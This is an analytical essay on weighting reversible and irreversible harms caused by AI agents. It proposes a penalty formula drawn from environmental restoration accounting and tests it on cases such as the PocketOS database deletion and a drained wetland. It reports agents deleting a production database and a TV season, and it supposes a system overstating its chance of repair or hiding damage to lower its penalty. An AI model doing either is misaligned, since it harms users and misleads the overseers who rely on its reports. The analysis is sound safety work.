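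People can also trust a backup too much. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a Swedish newspaper's October 2026 report that an agent deleted a finished season of a television programme. The backup had failed, so editors had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

### What the grades leave out

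Trustees would count the two days that PocketOS's customers went without their data, even though the data came back. None of the three frameworks grades an action by how long the loss lasts. Repairing an R3 action might take an hour or a year. With the formula for temporary loss and a 3% annual discount rate, a two-day outage counts as 0.00016 of a permanent loss, so about 6,200 such outages would equal one permanent loss. That figure treats all days alike, but a rental firm needs its bookings more on a busy Saturday than on a quiet night.

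The grades don't measure the size of a loss either. Deleting one unique photograph and deleting a hospital's only archive both fall into R4. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this and say that reversibility should not replace a judgment of severity. Used alone, though, their suggested rules would let an agent make a large restorable change without asking but forbid it to delete a trivial note that nobody had copied.

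Much of the harm from the PocketOS deletion fell on people who had no part in the agent's work. On the Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and expected the billing records to take weeks to correct. Because these outsiders had already acted on the altered data, the deletion fails the third requirement for exact restoration, even though the data was recovered. Failing that requirement only rules out a grade of R1 and doesn't measure what the drivers and rental firms lost. For compensable actions, the frameworks' test is whether the result is acceptable under the user's new request or to the party responsible for the action, whereas trustees have to consider whether the replacement benefits the people who suffered the loss.

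The frameworks also lack any lasting record of whether repairs worked. POLAR never carries out the undo steps it proposes. Waghmare and Sufi did carry out some undo steps, and found that the documented undo for a Git commit fails to restore everything if a merge is in progress. However, their Git and database tests covered only six of the 536 tools.

Support records are a poor substitute. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same call and asked whether any copy survived (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and didn't mention the disaster copies. Railway's software marked the thread as solved after a period without new messages. Anyone who calculated a recovery rate from such labels would count this case as a success. Press reports have a different bias, because routine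 restores from backup don't make news the way a deleted company database does.

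## A penalty built from restoration accounting

The frameworks for grading agents' actions have no term for how long a loss lasts or how large it is. Restoration accounting measures both, and past restorations provide estimates of the chance that a repair fails and the shortfall it leaves. The formula below combines these four quantities into a penalty for a single harm. The formula is new, and nobody appears to have tried it on an AI system.

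Suppose an action removes something completely, such as a marsh or a database, and someone starts to repair it at once. The penalty is

$$w\big[\,p\,(1-\delta^T+s\,\delta^T)+(1-p)\,\big]+C.$$

- $w$ is the weight of losing the thing forever, in the same units as the task reward.
- $p$ is the chance that the repair succeeds.
- $T$ is the number of years a successful repair takes.
- $\delta$ is the annual discount factor, which is $1/1.03$ at a rate of 3%.
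- $s$ is the lasting shortfall, the share that is still missing after a successful repair.
- $C$ is the cost of the repair, in the same units as $w$.

If the repair succeeds, the loss is total for $T$ years, which counts as $1-\delta^T$ of a total permanent loss, as in habitat equivalency analysis. A share $s$ then stays missing forever, which adds $s\,\delta^T$ because this loss starts only after $T$ years. If the repair fails, the whole loss is permanent and has a weight of 1.

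Multiplying out the bracket gives a shorter form:

$$w\big[1-p\,(1-s)\,\delta^T\big]+C.$$

The reduction in the penalty depends on the product of the repair's chance of success, completeness and speed, so even a certain and immediate repair barely reduces the penalty if it restores almost nothing.

The next table applies the formula, without $C$, to a harm that takes ten years to repair. The 13% shortfall comes from studies of restored land, and the 80% chance of success is only an illustration.

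| Share of a permanent loss | At 1% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair certain and complete | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Repair certain, 13% shortfall | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 80% chance of repair, 13% shortfall | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

At a 3% discount rate, one permanent harm weighs as much as 3.9 repairable ones if repair is certain and complete, but only 2.1 if we include the shortfall and the risk of failure. The discount rate also matters less in the last row, because the shortfall and the risk add a permanent loss that doesn't depend on how long the repair takes. With these figures, even a harm repaired instantly would weigh 0.30 times as much as a permanent one, so a permanent harm could never count for more than 3.3 repairable ones.

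The repair is worth attempting only if $C$ is less than $w\,p\,(1-s)\,\delta^T$, the loss it is expected to prevent. If it costs more, the system should leave the damage alone and accept a penalty of $w$. The system can choose between repairs in the same way. Suppose a database is worth \$1 million. Restoring yesterday's backup takes an hour, costs \$500 and loses 0.1% of the data, while reconstructing all the data takes a week and costs \$5,000. If both are certain to work, the penalty is about \$1,500 with the backup and \$5,600 with the full reconstruction.

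*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also treats recovery as an optimisation problem, in which an agent chooses both its steps and the safe state it aims for. The paper scores the whole sequence of steps, because two repairs with the same result can differ in how acceptable their steps are. The penalty formula in this section has no term for that difference, so a repair that causes further damage needs a separate penalty.

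### Four test cases

All the figures below use a 3% rate and leave out the cost of repair. Apart from the wetland's shortfall, the inputs are assumptions.

| Case | Chance of repair | Time | Shortfall | Share of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database with a backup | 99% | 2 days | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Leaked medical record | Any | Any | 100% | 1 |
| Drained wetland | 80% | 10 years | 13% | 0.48 |
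| Death | 0 | None | None | 1 |

If the database is worth \$1 million, the loss is weighted at about \$11,150. The 1% chance that the backup fails accounts for \$10,000 of this, the lost day of data for \$990 and the outage for \$160. The owner should therefore test the backup before paying for faster restores. The \$160 covers only the owner's use of the database, so losses to customers like those of PocketOS should be counted separately. The shortfall should also include any later work that the restore erases, which Waghmare and Sufi recommend testing for.

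For the leaked record, the penalty depends on how the designer describes the loss. If the loss is "a message in the wrong mailbox", deleting the message is a certain, instant and free repair, and the penalty is zero. If the loss is the patient's privacy, deletion restores nothing and the penalty is $w$. Waghmare and Sufi rule out the first description by never letting anyone lower the grade of a disclosure. A designer could similarly fix $s$ at 1 for every disclosure, although this would be too harsh if the record went to a doctor at another hospital who is bound to keep it confidential. The formula also assumes that the loss is complete at the start, but a leak can get worse for years as people copy the record.

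The formula suits the wetland best, since the time term comes from marshes. In Atkinson and colleagues' data, the 13% shortfall has a confidence interval of about 6 to 20%, which puts the result between 0.44 and 0.52. The choice of indicator matters more, since the 50% shortfall in soil carbon that other researchers found in restored wetlands gives 0.70. These figures are somewhat too high for a wetland that recovers gradually.

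For a death, the share is 1 and the formula returns just $w$. That share is correct, but a leaked record or a lost wisdom tooth also gets a share of 1, because the share measures only how permanent a harm is. Any difference in seriousness has to come from $w$. The price that governments put on small risks of death can't be used to set $w$ when a system is nearly certain to kill someone.

### Legal criteria for reversibility

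Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act governs how the European Commission may add uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems. It takes effect for those uses on 2 December 2027. One criterion is how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical means available. The Commission may not count an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights.

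A shop's deleted stock list could pass this test, but a death could not. A leaked diagnosis would also fail, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. So would a broken wrist that heals in six weeks, although its value under the formula is 0.003 of a permanent loss. The Commission has to use other criteria to separate a broken wrist from a death, such as the intensity of the harm and the number of people affected.

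The exclusion is crude, but it stops a provider from arguing that a harm is easy to reverse just because the record is easy to correct. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops someone's housing benefit. An official can correct the entry in a minute, but the claimant may have lost their home by then. A designer who used the formula could make the same mistake by measuring $T$ and $s$ for the database entry instead of the person.

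Under the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which are not specific to AI, companies judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". In the formula, scale and scope belong in $w$, while irremediable character corresponds to a low $p$ or a high $s$.

Under the principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The formula can help apply this rule. Suppose two harms have the same $w$. One weighs 0.9 of a permanent loss whatever anyone does this month, and the other weighs 0.3 if someone acts today but 0.9 if they wait. The second should come first, because delay adds 0.6 to its weight and nothing to the weight of the first. Companies are also responsible for omissions under the principles, whereas a system with an inaction baseline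 is not.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) grades types of harm by reversibility and gives moral reasons for the ranking. It classes psychological harm as partly reversible but often persistent, which in the formula means a long $T$ and some lasting $s$. Its most persuasive reason is that a reversible harm lets the person responsible make amends. Its argument that rational people would reject a system that permits irreversible harm goes too far, since it would rule out roads and surgery.

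### What the loss is measured against

The weight $w$ has to be the loss that the system caused, which depends on what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues turn their comparison with a default action into a rule for decisions in *Counterfactual Harm*. The system chooses the action that maximises

$$U-\lambda h,$$

where $U$ is the person's utility, $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is an extra weight on harm. They applied this to a statistical model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Reducing the dose from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit. The result comes from a model and not from patients, but it shows how much harm a system can cause for a small gain if nobody penalises harm separately.

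They also prove that any objective based only on actions and outcomes can favour needlessly harmful actions after circumstances change. A designer therefore can't set $w$ once by giving "the marsh is gone" a fixed score. If a storm would have destroyed the marsh next year anyway, a system that drains it today has caused only a year's loss.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern object to this kind of comparison. They imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. By a simple comparison, the drone did no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues instead ask whether the bomb actually caused the deaths, and whether the outcome was worse than a default level of utility. By both tests, the drone harmed the refugees.

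Their definition also penalizes the robot that rescues a vase from the conveyor belt and then smashes it, which the simple comparison does not. If the default is an intact vase, the robot caused the breakage. But the same reasoning could penalize the system for the permanent loss of a marsh that had only one year left. The trustees' baseline is more accurate for deciding how much restoration somebody owes. The causal definition is better at ensuring that a system is penalized for damage it causes, even when a disaster that never happened would have caused the same damage.

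The two accounts can give quite different numbers. *Quantifying Harm* puts the share of patients harmed under Richens and colleagues' two treatments at 16% and 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. It counts a patient who dies under the first treatment as harmed if the second would have saved them. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. A designer who wants to penalise neglect therefore needs a default of adequate care.

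### Who estimates the chance of repair

A system that is penalized less for repairable harm gains by overstating $p$, the probability of repair. Suppose an instant and complete repair works half the time. The penalty should be $0.5w$, but a system that reports a 99% chance of repair receives a penalty of only $0.01w$, a fiftieth of the correct amount.

The designer can estimate $p$ from trial repairs on test copies and set it to zero for any untried repair. If 100 trials in a row succeed, the failure rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. Waghmare and Sufi argue that an undo command does not by itself justify letting an agent act alone. They want each claim that an action can be undone to specify the affected state, the saved information and the conditions under which the recovery works, so that someone can test it.

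Even when errors in $p$ are unintentional, a system that compares a thousand possible actions will tend to pick one whose $p$ is too high, because the overestimate lowers that action's penalty. Cautious estimates reduce this bias but don't remove it.

Another remedy is to apply the penalty year by year. If the system receives a penalty of $(1-\delta)w$ for each year that the thing is missing, the discounted penalties over $T$ years add up to $w(1-\delta^T)$, exactly the time term in the formula. The total then depends on the actual repair rather than a forecast, and the system has a reason to finish quickly. But this rewards a system for hiding the damage, and if operators switch the system off after a week, it never receives most of the penalty. A larger $w$ solves neither problem. The designer needs a firm rule that the system can't supply the evidence for its own repairs.

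### When repairs compete

The formula treats each harm as if it were the only one to repair. Suppose a team can restore one database a day, and an agent deletes 100. If the designer sets $T$ to one day for each database, the total is 100 database-days of lost use. But the team restores them one at a time, so the last database is unavailable for 100 days and the actual total is 5,050 database-days.

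For a single agent, a penalty can correct this if $T$ includes time in the queue. It works less well when many agents rely on the same team, since each would need to know what the others are about to break. Shared backups are a worse problem because the formula ignores how failures are correlated. If a hundred databases each have an independent backup with a 1% chance of failure, the expected loss is one database. Putting all hundred backups on one server with a 1% chance of failure leaves the expected loss and the penalty unchanged, but creates a 1% chance of losing everything. Limits on how much damage may await repair at once, and on how much may depend on a single backup, would distinguish the two arrangements.

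### Losers and beneficiaries

An operator can meet the full penalty without helping anyone it harmed. For example, it could replace one town's marsh with an equally good one beside another town. The two towns together would then have no lasting shortfall, but $s$ would be 1 for people in the first town.

The designer can correct this within the price by calculating $s$ separately for each affected group and giving no credit for benefits to others. Under the UN principles, a company's good works likewise do not offset a failure to respect human rights. *Quantifying Harm* proposes a further penalty, $\alpha$, that applies when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The groups must be listed in advance, so a group that nobody thought of gets no protection.

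### When the reward is high enough

The most serious objection is that $w$ is finite. If the penalty for a death is \$10 million, the system will kill someone for a reward of \$11 million. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a related puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which most people judge one early death worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if a headache has any weight above zero and the designer adds up the harms, enough headaches will outweigh the death.

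Raising $w$ doesn't work, because the same value also applies to ordinary risks. In another example from *Quantifying Harm*, a driverless car has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and half that chance if it drives at 80% of the speed limit. At \$10 million per death, the extra risk of driving at the limit costs \$5 a trip, which a passenger in a hurry might reasonably accept. At \$10 billion it costs \$5,000, and the car would never drive at the limit. No single price both lets the car drive normally and stops a system from killing a particular person for a large reward.

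The designer would keep the ordinary penalty for the first job, handling small risks, and do the second with a limit on the total risk of death that the system may impose on any one person, however large the reward. The loss of anything unique, such as the last recording of a language, needs a limit for the same reason. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a related theorem that neither reviewing an AI agent's actions nor being able to undo them can substitute for preventing irreversible harm. In the penalty formula, faster repair does not lower the penalty once $p$ is zero.

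*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a working example of a limit on harm. The software narrows the options an expert chooses from, and it does harm when it causes an expert who would have been right alone to choose wrongly. The user sets a maximum for this harm, and the method finds settings that stay below it. But the limit applies to the average over all cases, so it would not protect a particular patient, for example.

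The list of protected things has to be short, or the limits would stop the robot in Krakovna and colleagues' example from making its omelette. Even a short list can leave a system with no permitted option, as when a car must hit one of two people. *Quantifying Harm* has a fallback. If $\alpha$ is very large, a policy that singles out no group always beats one that does. When every policy singles out some group, $\alpha$ applies to all of them, so the choice depends on the sum of the individual harms.
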